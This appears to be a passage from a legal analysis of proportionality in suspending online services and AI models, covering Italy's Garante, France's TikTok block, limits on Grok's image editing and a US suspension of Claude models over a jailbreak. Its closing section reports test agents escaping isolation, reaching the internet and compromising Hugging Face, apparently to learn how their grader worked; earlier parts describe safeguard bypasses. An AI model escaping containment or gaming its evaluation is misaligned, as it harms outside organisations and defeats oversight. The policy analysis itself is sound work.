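The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, handled DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular almost overnight in January 2025, a little differently. It first asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored them. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply wholly inadequate and ordered an immediate halt on 30 January, two days after announcing its questions. The reply gave it a better reason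 for urgency than it had given for ChatGPT, because a company that denies being subject to the law is unlikely to meet a deadline. The order could not affect people who ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's openly available model on their own computers.

The authority has also used milder measures. After complaints about fake images and voices of real people, it issued a formal warning to users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff (Garante, 2026). A warning makes sense when much of the harm comes from how people use a service that also has harmless uses.

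### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

New Caledonia is a French territory in the South Pacific. In May 2024 riots broke out there over a plan to change who could vote in local elections. Several people died within two days, armed groups attacked drivers at roadblocks, and prisoners mutinied in the capital, Nouméa. On 14 May the French prime minister decided to block TikTok throughout the territory. The block began the next day and ended on 29 May.

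France's emergency law allows the interior minister to cut off an online service that incites or glorifies terrorism. The prime minister relied instead on a doctrine developed by judges, under which the government may take urgent measures in exceptional circumstances that no statute provides for. The human-rights group Ligue des droits de l'homme, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and three individuals challenged the decision.

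The Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, ruled on 1 April 2025. It accepted that the doctrine can cover a total block of an online service, but only on these conditions:

- The circumstances must be exceptional, and the block must be indispensable for dealing with them.
- No technical means of taking a milder measure may be immediately available.
- The block must be temporary and last no longer than the authorities need to find a milder measure and put it in place.

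The judges accepted that the riots were exceptional, that TikTok's algorithm was spreading users' calls to violence very quickly, and that the government had no milder technical measure ready when it acted. The government could therefore lawfully have blocked TikTok for a fixed period while it looked for a milder measure, if necessary with the company's help. They suggested blocking certain functions of the platform, a kind of measure that regulators later considered for Grok's image generator.

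The block was unlawful because the prime minister had cut off TikTok indefinitely, for as long as the unrest continued, without making the block depend on milder measures remaining impossible. The judges held that this disproportionately restricted freedom of expression and access to information, but they did not say that two weeks was too long.

Under this ruling, the government must keep reassessing whether a total block is necessary. On the first day, it may be the least restrictive measure that works, because no alternative is ready. A week later, engineers may be able to turn off recommendations in the territory while leaving private messages and searches available. An order that lasts as long as the riots gives the government no reason to check whether a less restrictive measure has become possible.

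*The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the ruling could greatly expand the executive's emergency powers. The objection has force, because parliament had allowed such blocks under the emergency law only in connection with terrorism, and the judges let the prime minister go further. They answered that the doctrine they relied on was well established and applies only if existing legal powers are not enough. Whether they are enough depends heavily on the government's own description of the emergency, at least until a court can examine it.

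### Review after the block had ended

La Quadrature du Net applied on 17 May 2024 to have the TikTok block lifted, and the urgent-applications judge refused on 23 May. According to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*, the applicants had not shown that the block had immediate and concrete consequences for them. All the other social networks and the press were still available. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judge also considered, in the government's favour, that the measure was limited and temporary and that the government believed it had helped to calm the unrest.

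The judge thus treated the block as temporary, although the prime minister had set no end date, an omission that later made the block unlawful. The government had told the court that it would end the block when the situation allowed, but TikTok came back more than 24 hours after the state of emergency had ended, according to *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* by La Quadrature du Net, one of the parties.

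The full court ruled ten months after the block ended. Its judgment set rules for future governments and awarded each group of challengers 3,000 euros in costs, but it could not restore the access people in New Caledonia had lost. RWE and BASF also won only after the measures against them had had most of their effect. A government that expects a ruling to come this late has little reason to fear a lawsuit over a short suspension, even if it expects to lose.

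An expiry date offers some protection even without a judge. When a 14-day order ends, the system comes back unless the authority renews the order and gives reasons based on what it has learned, whereas an indefinite order stays in force if the authority does nothing. An expiry date also gives a judge hearing an urgent application something to check, such as whether officials have contacted the company about milder measures.

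A company could wait for a time-limited order to run out instead of repairing its system, so the authority should be able to renew the order if the danger continues. It can count the company's delay as a reason for renewal. A short first period would still be sensible for most AI systems, because a company can often change a setting or add a filter in days.

### The French conditions applied to Italy

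The March order against ChatGPT would fail the French condition on duration because it had no end date. It was to last until the authority decided otherwise, after an investigation of unknown length. The decision of 11 April largely fixed this by naming the changes that would allow the service to resume. A court might still have annulled the March order, since the French judges assessed the prime minister's decision as it stood when he made it and annulled it even though the TikTok block had long ended.

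The result is less clear on milder measures. The Garante could not build an age check itself, and OpenAI had not offered one by 30 March. A French court might accept that nothing milder was immediately available and allow a block of a week or two. But the Garante hadn't asked OpenAI, which was ready to talk within days. The Garante could also have demanded that OpenAI stop using Italian conversations for training while the chatbot kept running. That would have dealt with one of the complaints, though not with the risk to children.

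The French court required exceptional circumstances, such as the deadly riots in New Caledonia, because no statute allowed the prime minister to block TikTok. Italy had no comparable emergency, but the Garante did not need one because the GDPR expressly allows an authority to halt data processing. The Garante needed a breach of the law and a proportionate response, as well as some urgency to justify acting before it had heard OpenAI.

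The two services also differ in what people lose when they are suspended. Residents use TikTok to talk to one another, so a government that blocks it during a political conflict may silence its critics along with the rioters. This is why the French judges gave so much weight to freedom of expression. People in Italy lost a source of information and a writing tool, but they could still publish whatever they wanted. A court would probably give an authority more discretion to suspend a chatbot than a social network, though the difference is smaller if millions of people use the chatbot to follow the news or write about politics.

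The French government objected to what some users posted on TikTok, while the Garante objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. Removing the violent videos would have solved the problem in New Caledonia. If OpenAI had no legal basis for using people's data, each further day of use was another breach, and filtering ChatGPT's answers would not have ended it. That supports halting the unlawful use quickly, but it does not explain why the Garante left the halt open-ended, since an order that expired after two weeks unless renewed would have stopped the same processing in the meantime.

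## Restrictions on Grok's image generator

The Garante objected to things about ChatGPT that users could not see, such as the use of their data for training, whereas the harm from Grok was public. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of his social network X can give it instructions in their posts. From late December 2025, many of them told it to undress real people in photos, including children, or put them in sexual poses, and it posted the results on X. Anyone could test this with a photo and a short instruction, so the authorities had little trouble proving the harm, but it was harder to decide how much of Grok to switch off.

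### Estimates of the number of images

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in eleven days and found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few cases in the sample, the true number could be about a fifth lower or higher through sampling error alone. The group also estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images of all kinds, but it counted people in underwear or swimwear, and many such pictures are legal.

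An authority did not need a more exact count. Even 2,000 such images of children in eleven days would justify restricting the function that produced them, because hardly anyone would lose anything of value from the restriction.

### Restricting users, functions and territories

| Step in early 2026 | What it restricted | Other options at the time |
|---|---|---|
| X threatens users who request illegal images | Nothing | Harsher: turn off photo editing |
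| X limits image editing to paying users | One user group | Harsher: turn it off for everyone |
| X stops Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes | One function | Harsher: turn off all image generation |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines block Grok | The whole chatbot, in one territory | Milder: demand limits on images only |
| British and EU regulators open investigations | Nothing | Harsher: an interim order, or in Britain a court-ordered block |

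Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's first response, which threatened anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. Grok kept producing the images, and X had to find the people who asked for them.

The company then limited image editing to paying users, as Digital Watch's *EU warns X over Grok AI image abuse* reported. Restricting a dangerous function to certain users makes sense when they have a good reason to use it, as approved laboratories might with a model's biological abilities. Nobody has a good reason to undress a stranger in an image, and subscribers could still do it. The limit probably reduced the number of images and made abusers easier to trace through their payment details, so it was suitable. But X could have turned the function off for everyone with little loss.

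In mid-January X stopped Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too. In countries where such images are illegal, it also blocked Grok on X from generating them at all. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, called X's measures a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

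Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images after the new limits, even when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and guides to getting round the limits were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Grok's safety team had reportedly consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, so a regulator had reason not to rely on the company's promises alone.

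When a harm is this frequent, an authority can test how well a milder measure works. Suppose testers give Grok the same 100 instructions every week, and it carries out 80 of them before a filter is added and 20 afterwards. Like the filter on medicine questions, this one protects people less well than the harsher step, which here is turning off the editing of people's photos, so the choice depends on balancing. Balancing favours the harsher step because the loss is small. A swimwear shop could no longer use Grok to put a new bikini on a photo of its model, but it could use other software for that and keep Grok for everything else.

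Indonesia blocked the whole chatbot on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later, followed by the Philippines. All three restored access within a few weeks, after the company promised safeguards. The European test does not apply to these countries, but the French conditions for blocking TikTok are a useful comparison. When Indonesia acted, subscribers could still edit photos, and the government could not itself turn off just that function. A short block was therefore defensible. Blocking the whole chatbot became harder to defend a few days later, when X showed that it could limit the function, unless a government had tested the new limits and found them inadequate.

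### The British and Irish investigations

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X answered in time, and Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January.

British law covered only part of the problem. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act applies to images that users share, as they do on X. It generally does not apply to an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic, and then the main duty is to keep it from children. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. If X had switched off image generation completely, users could have moved to that service.

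Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it. The court can make an interim order only if it is "appropriate and proportionate" to prevent significant harm, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Any of these orders would affect X as a whole, which millions of people use to discuss politics and news. Ofcom described blocking as a significant step because of its effect on freedom of expression. An order to turn off photo editing would fit the harm much better, but it is not among these emergency measures.

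In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested Grok on X with their own accounts (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*). In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints about it. It had found that some users could see pornography without an age check, and X had fixed this when Ofcom raised it. By then, nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had not yet made any findings about the sexualised images.

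Britain's data protection authority also announced an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. Later that month the Irish authority, X's lead regulator under the GDPR, opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' personal data to make the images. It has the same power to limit data processing that the Garante used against ChatGPT, and could apply it to photo editing alone.

### Interim measures under the Digital Services Act

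The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 26 January the European Commission began investigating whether X had done this for Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised", in a statement reprinted in Mann's *EC probes Grok, X* (2026).

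A platform can keep offering a function while the Commission investigates it, unless the Commission orders interim measures. Article 70 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, sets these conditions:

- The Commission is conducting proceedings that may end in a decision that the platform broke the law.
- The matter is urgent because users of the service risk serious damage.
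- There is a prima facie infringement, meaning that a first look at the evidence points to a breach.
- The order lasts for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew.

The Commission had a good case on most of these points. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. If she is right, the reports are strong evidence of a prima facie infringement.

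Urgency was harder to show because X had introduced its mid-January limits before the case began. The Commission would have needed tests like Reuters's to show that serious damage was still likely. Article 70 also refers to damage to users of the service, and a schoolgirl whose classmate uploads her photo may not have an account on X. But many victims did use X, since people often took the photos from their posts.

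A proportionate order could have required X to turn off the editing of real people's photos in the EU for three months. This would have been much milder than suspending the whole chatbot. X could hardly have argued that compliance was impossible, since it had already limited the function itself.

The Commission does not appear to have made such an order, and its case was still open on 3 December 2026. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches and accepted X's proposed remedies for them in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Slow cases are common under the DSA. The Commission opened one against Meta in April 2024 and published its preliminary findings about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the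 Digital Services Act* (2026).

The Commission may have held back from issuing an order because X had set its own limits. But X could lift those limits whenever it liked, and they worked badly. A three-month order would have placed little burden on X and given the Commission a binding rule to enforce while it investigated.

### The ban on systems that make such images

Lawmakers banned such systems before the investigators finished. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus contained no ban. The Council and the European Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

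It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images, videos or audio made without consent. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not market a system in either of two situations:

1. The system is meant to produce such material.
2. The system foreseeably and repeatedly produces it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

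The first rule covers "nudification" apps, which are built to undress people in photos, and the second covers general systems such as Grok. An organisation breaks the ban only if it uses a system to make the prohibited material. The Act's duties for users do not apply to private individuals, so criminal law has to cover someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour.

For nudification apps, the ban settles most questions of proportionality. A provider can no longer argue that a warning to users would be enough, or that an authority has underestimated the app's value to its customers, because the legislature has already weighed those interests for every such app. Companies know the rule in advance, and an authority can use the AI Act's procedure for unlawful systems, which requires a breach. The authority still has to choose between correction, withdrawal and recall, but correcting an app whose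 only purpose is illegal would mean removing most of what it does.

Much of the weighing still has to be done for Grok. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They can include refusal training, filters and limits on use. It is unclear whether a filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts would be adequate, since it would still let 10,000 images through if users made a million attempts in a week.

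A fixed ban also needs a fixed boundary. This one does not cover realistic pictures of partly naked adults if their intimate parts are covered and they are not engaged in sexual activity. It would therefore not cover many of the bikini pictures from January, though they humiliated the women in them. The boundary protects harmless images, such as those from apps for trying on clothes, but someone who knows it can make images that fall just outside the ban. An authority acting under the DSA could still consider such pictures as part of a wider pattern of abuse.

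In comments published by the Council of the EU, Finland warned that new prohibitions would delay the AI Omnibus and make the law less predictable, while Ireland supported the ban. The digital-rights network EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) called the ban rushed, pointed out that the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions, and criticized the fact that companies may still export systems that are illegal in the EU. The speed mattered less here than it would for an uncertain risk, because no new study is likely to show that digitally undressing people without their consent is harmless. When a risk is uncertain, a temporary order has the advantage that an authority can let it expire if new evidence shows that the danger was exaggerated, whereas a ban stays until lawmakers change it.

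The ban has had little visible effect so far. A day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms.

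Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or better enforcement of the old ones. A small nudification website is not a very large platform, so the DSA's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks did not apply to it. The new ban fills that gap. The Commission already had the power to act on Grok on X. It is also responsible for enforcing the new ban against AI built into very large platforms, and under the preamble its assessment starts from the platform's own risk reports. X left Grok out of those reports, so the Commission will probably have to test the system itself.

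## The American suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced the American company Anthropic to take its two most capable AI models offline because of a weakness in one model's safeguards. It had much less evidence of harm than the regulators dealing with Grok, who could point to thousands of harmful images. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used the weakness. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time Washington had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The European test did not bind the US officials, but a court applying it would have found some parts of their order much easier to defend than others.

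### From the release to the return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who used it to defend their own software.

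Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With it, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary. The National Security Agency checked the finding and concluded that users could remove the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

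On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source close to the company said they gave it 90 minutes. After several tense calls, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

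The two sides negotiated for more than two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of US organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests than before.

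Some of these commitments have little to do with the bypass. An executive order of 2 June had invited companies to submit new models for testing but gave the government no means of stopping a release (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic had promised to give officials early access to its future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Italy's data protection authority also used a suspension to obtain changes from OpenAI, but those changes concerned breaches it had named in its order.

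### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the bypass a grave matter that made a cyber weapon operable. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". The article also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with it.

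Anthropic published its account on the evening of the shutdown, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that experts already knew about, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

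Anthropic later ran the comparison more thoroughly. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, an outside security researcher who had read the findings said Amazon's staff were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

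Anthropic measured how dangerous the answers in Amazon's report were, while the officials were worried about what else the technique might unlock. If someone tricks a very capable model into doing an easy task, a weaker model's success at the same task does not show that the trick is harmless. To find out, testers would have to try the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, and the government has published no evidence that it did. Anthropic's account is better supported, though most of the support comes from Anthropic itself, which wanted the suspension lifted.

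### The legal basis and the undisclosed reasons

Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department has often given such notice in private letters to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

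Neither power clearly covers a chatbot, because the model stays on the company's servers while a user abroad sends questions and gets answers. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department itself had advised that remote access to software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the export rules to remote access, apparently because its members thought existing law did not cover it. The second power also applies only to certain countries, but Lutnick used it against foreigners from every country, a mismatch that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls odd.

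In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless considered the legal framework plausible on its face, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. Legion, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. In Europe, a court would address the dispute over legal authority before proportionality, because a limit on a Charter right needs a basis in law.

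The government also did not disclose most of its reasons. Lutnick wrote that the models might be diverted to foreign military intelligence, but he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said on the day that it had received only verbal evidence.

Officials had good reason not to publish the details, because attackers can use a working bypass. But that does not explain why they gave so little information to Anthropic, which had already heard about the bypass from Amazon and was the only company that could repair it. RWE was in a similar position at Biblis, where the German judges insisted on a formal hearing. A court can review secret evidence without publishing it. Experts with security clearance could have examined the National Security Agency's findings, much as the Hague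 judges suggested for SyRI's risk model.

### Marginal risk

A European court would readily accept the aim of preventing cyberattacks and keeping hacking tools from hostile armies, but it might ask whether that was the real aim. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the new controls. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the controls. The timing is suspicious, but officials also had a specific report about one model, and a court would probably want stronger evidence before calling the order a pretext.

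Suitability depends on marginal risk, the danger that a system adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose criminals with access to Fable 5 would break into 100 companies in a month, but could break into 90 of them with the next best model. A suspension would then prevent only 10 break-ins. If security teams would have used Fable 5 to stop 15 of the 100, the suspension would lead to five more break-ins, 90 instead of 85.

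The second possibility worried many security experts. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that more than 80 of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to the models, said they had significant benefits for cyberdefence as well as serious risks. A measure that helps attackers more than it hinders them is unsuitable, but nobody has published figures that would let a court judge which effect was larger.

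If five companies sell equally dangerous models, suspending any one model achieves almost nothing, and each company can truthfully say so. A regulator that always accepted this marginal-risk argument could never act against any of the companies, even though the five models together might do great damage. The regulator can avoid this problem by restricting all models of equal ability at once.

An administration official said that other models did not pose the same risk because none had reached Mythos's level. That answers the objection only if the bypass gave access to Mythos-level abilities, and not just to what Amazon had demonstrated, which GPT-5.5 could also do. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, so Anthropic was no longer the only company affected. But an American order cannot take a Chinese model such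 as Kimi off the market.

Even a lead of a few weeks can be worth protecting. The official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which the official thought could happen within weeks. A short suspension makes sense on that reasoning, but only if the people repairing the software can keep using the model to find flaws, and for the first two weeks they could not.

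### An order against foreigners that stopped everyone

The order was partial on paper, because its terms allowed every American to keep using Fable 5. An authority could therefore argue that it had imposed only a restriction and that the company had chosen a total shutdown.

A court should count the effects that an authority could foresee, because otherwise the authority could escape review by writing narrow orders that no company can carry out narrowly. A company also should not be able to inflate the burden by switching off more than it has to, so the court should ask whether it could have complied more narrowly in the time it had. Anthropic had no time, since the order took effect at once and Lutnick threatened criminal penalties. With a week's notice, it might have been able to check the nationality of employees at its larger business customers, but the bypass would have stayed open that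 week.

The total shutdown was better suited to stopping the bypass than the order as written. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and most of the foreigners covered by the order had no interest in hacking. Rozenshtein pointed out that the order also shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed for the repair. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials drew the line at nationality because export control was the only legal tool at hand. An order that fits its aim so badly is hard to defend, even if its accidental effect is useful.

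### Necessity and balancing

To assess necessity, the court would have to treat the two models separately. The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and its safety depended on who could use it, which also worried officials. Before the June release, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for an earlier version of Mythos, and one of them was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Cutting off doubtful partners would have been much milder than cutting off all of them, and Anthropic had reportedly cut off one company quickly when the government asked about it. The release of 26 June again relied on a list of trusted users, which shows that officials considered such a list workable.

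The obvious alternative to suspending Fable 5 was to repair it while it stayed online. Sacks says Amodei refused, which would give the government a strong argument that it had no milder option. Anthropic's side says officials gave the company 90 minutes and no details, in which case they never tried the milder option. The finished classifier came 18 days later, so the court would have to consider what Anthropic could have done in the meantime. The company already sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and might have been able to send all security-related requests there for a few weeks. It is not publicly known whether that would have stopped the bypass.

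According to press accounts, officials initially insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no known technique can achieve this for any AI model, so the demand amounted to one for zero risk, which the judges in Pfizer did not allow. The government eventually dropped the demand and accepted the new classifier. The order was also to last "until further notice", so it would have failed the French condition that a block must have a time limit.

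Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. In its statement of 12 June, the company did not use that word but made a balancing argument. It objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry.

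Fable 5 was three days old when it was suspended, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so few customers can have come to depend on it. A British member of parliament said that hospitals and researchers were already using it, but nobody has shown that losing it harmed a patient. The benefit of the shutdown is harder to judge, since it could range from almost nothing to preventing a serious attack. The US government has not published any comparison of the harm and the benefit, though EU law would have required at least a brief one.

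Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria, and a court could use them to organise the evidence on the benefit side:

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the user gets beyond existing tools | None in Anthropic's tests; large according to officials |
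| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the technique opens up | Narrow according to Anthropic; all of them according to officials |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to mount an attack | Not publicly known |
| Discoverability | How easily others can obtain the technique | Disputed; officials said several companies had found a workaround |

Capability gain is another name for marginal risk, so the same jailbreak scores lower as weaker models improve, even though the attacks it permits are as harmful as before. The scale could therefore show falling severity while the world becomes more dangerous. The proposal also sets no score at which a government should step in. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and an authority that waited for that would act too late.

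### Thresholds proposed for US law

The June order was not based on any published standard, and both critics and supporters of regulation asked Congress for one. Anthropic (2026) proposed one in a policy framework dated June, and in October *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would constrain the government considerably more than the framework would.

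| | What the government must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Export order of June | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence | The Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's June framework | An evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite safeguards, or serious failings in the required evaluations | An agency, or a court at its request |
| Leaked draft of October | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | A federal court |

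Under the October draft, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a block, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

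According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. By contrast, EU judges reviewed the ban on antibiotics in feed only for manifest error. That ban would also have failed the October test because the danger was not imminent. The EU's threshold for general-purpose models, a "serious and substantiated concern", does not require imminence.

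Imminence would be especially hard to prove for a jailbreak. Officials may know that a technique works and that hostile groups want it, but they can rarely say when someone will use it. On the evidence made public in June, the Commerce Department would almost certainly have failed to prove imminence.

The draft also tells the court to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. His objection is mostly right. The court would already have considered that harm to some extent, because it must find a danger to more than 50 people before it reaches this step. But that finding does not distinguish a danger to 60 people from a danger to six million, and the court needs to know the size of the danger to weigh it against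 the harm of a block.

Critics contrasted the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members had introduced in July. Hashim considers the bill stronger because it requires evaluators to be licensed and makes it easier to block a model. Anthropic called the part of its draft that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it. It also objected to the continuing power to obtain injunctions that a separate Senate proposal would give the Commerce Department, according to a Punchbowl report summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*.

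Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the next suspension difficult after losing its two best models for 18 days, but its June framework contains a more balanced solution. When a catastrophe is imminent, an agency could impose a provisional order that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Under such a rule, Lutnick could have acted just as quickly, but he would have had to show a judge the evidence within that period or let Fable 5 return.

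## The European Commission and the AI agents that broke into outside systems

The US government stopped Fable 5 using export controls, which were not written for chatbots. The European Commission has had powers designed for AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a company, test its model and require it to take the model off the EU market. That summer, AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests. By early December the Commission had sent both companies questions but had not announced a restriction, withdrawal or recall.

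### The incidents and the Commission's response

In July OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how some 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, set up a message board and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that graded them worked. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

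Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had hacked into three other organisations (Fortune, 2026). Both companies were running internal tests, and the organisations they harmed had not agreed to take part.

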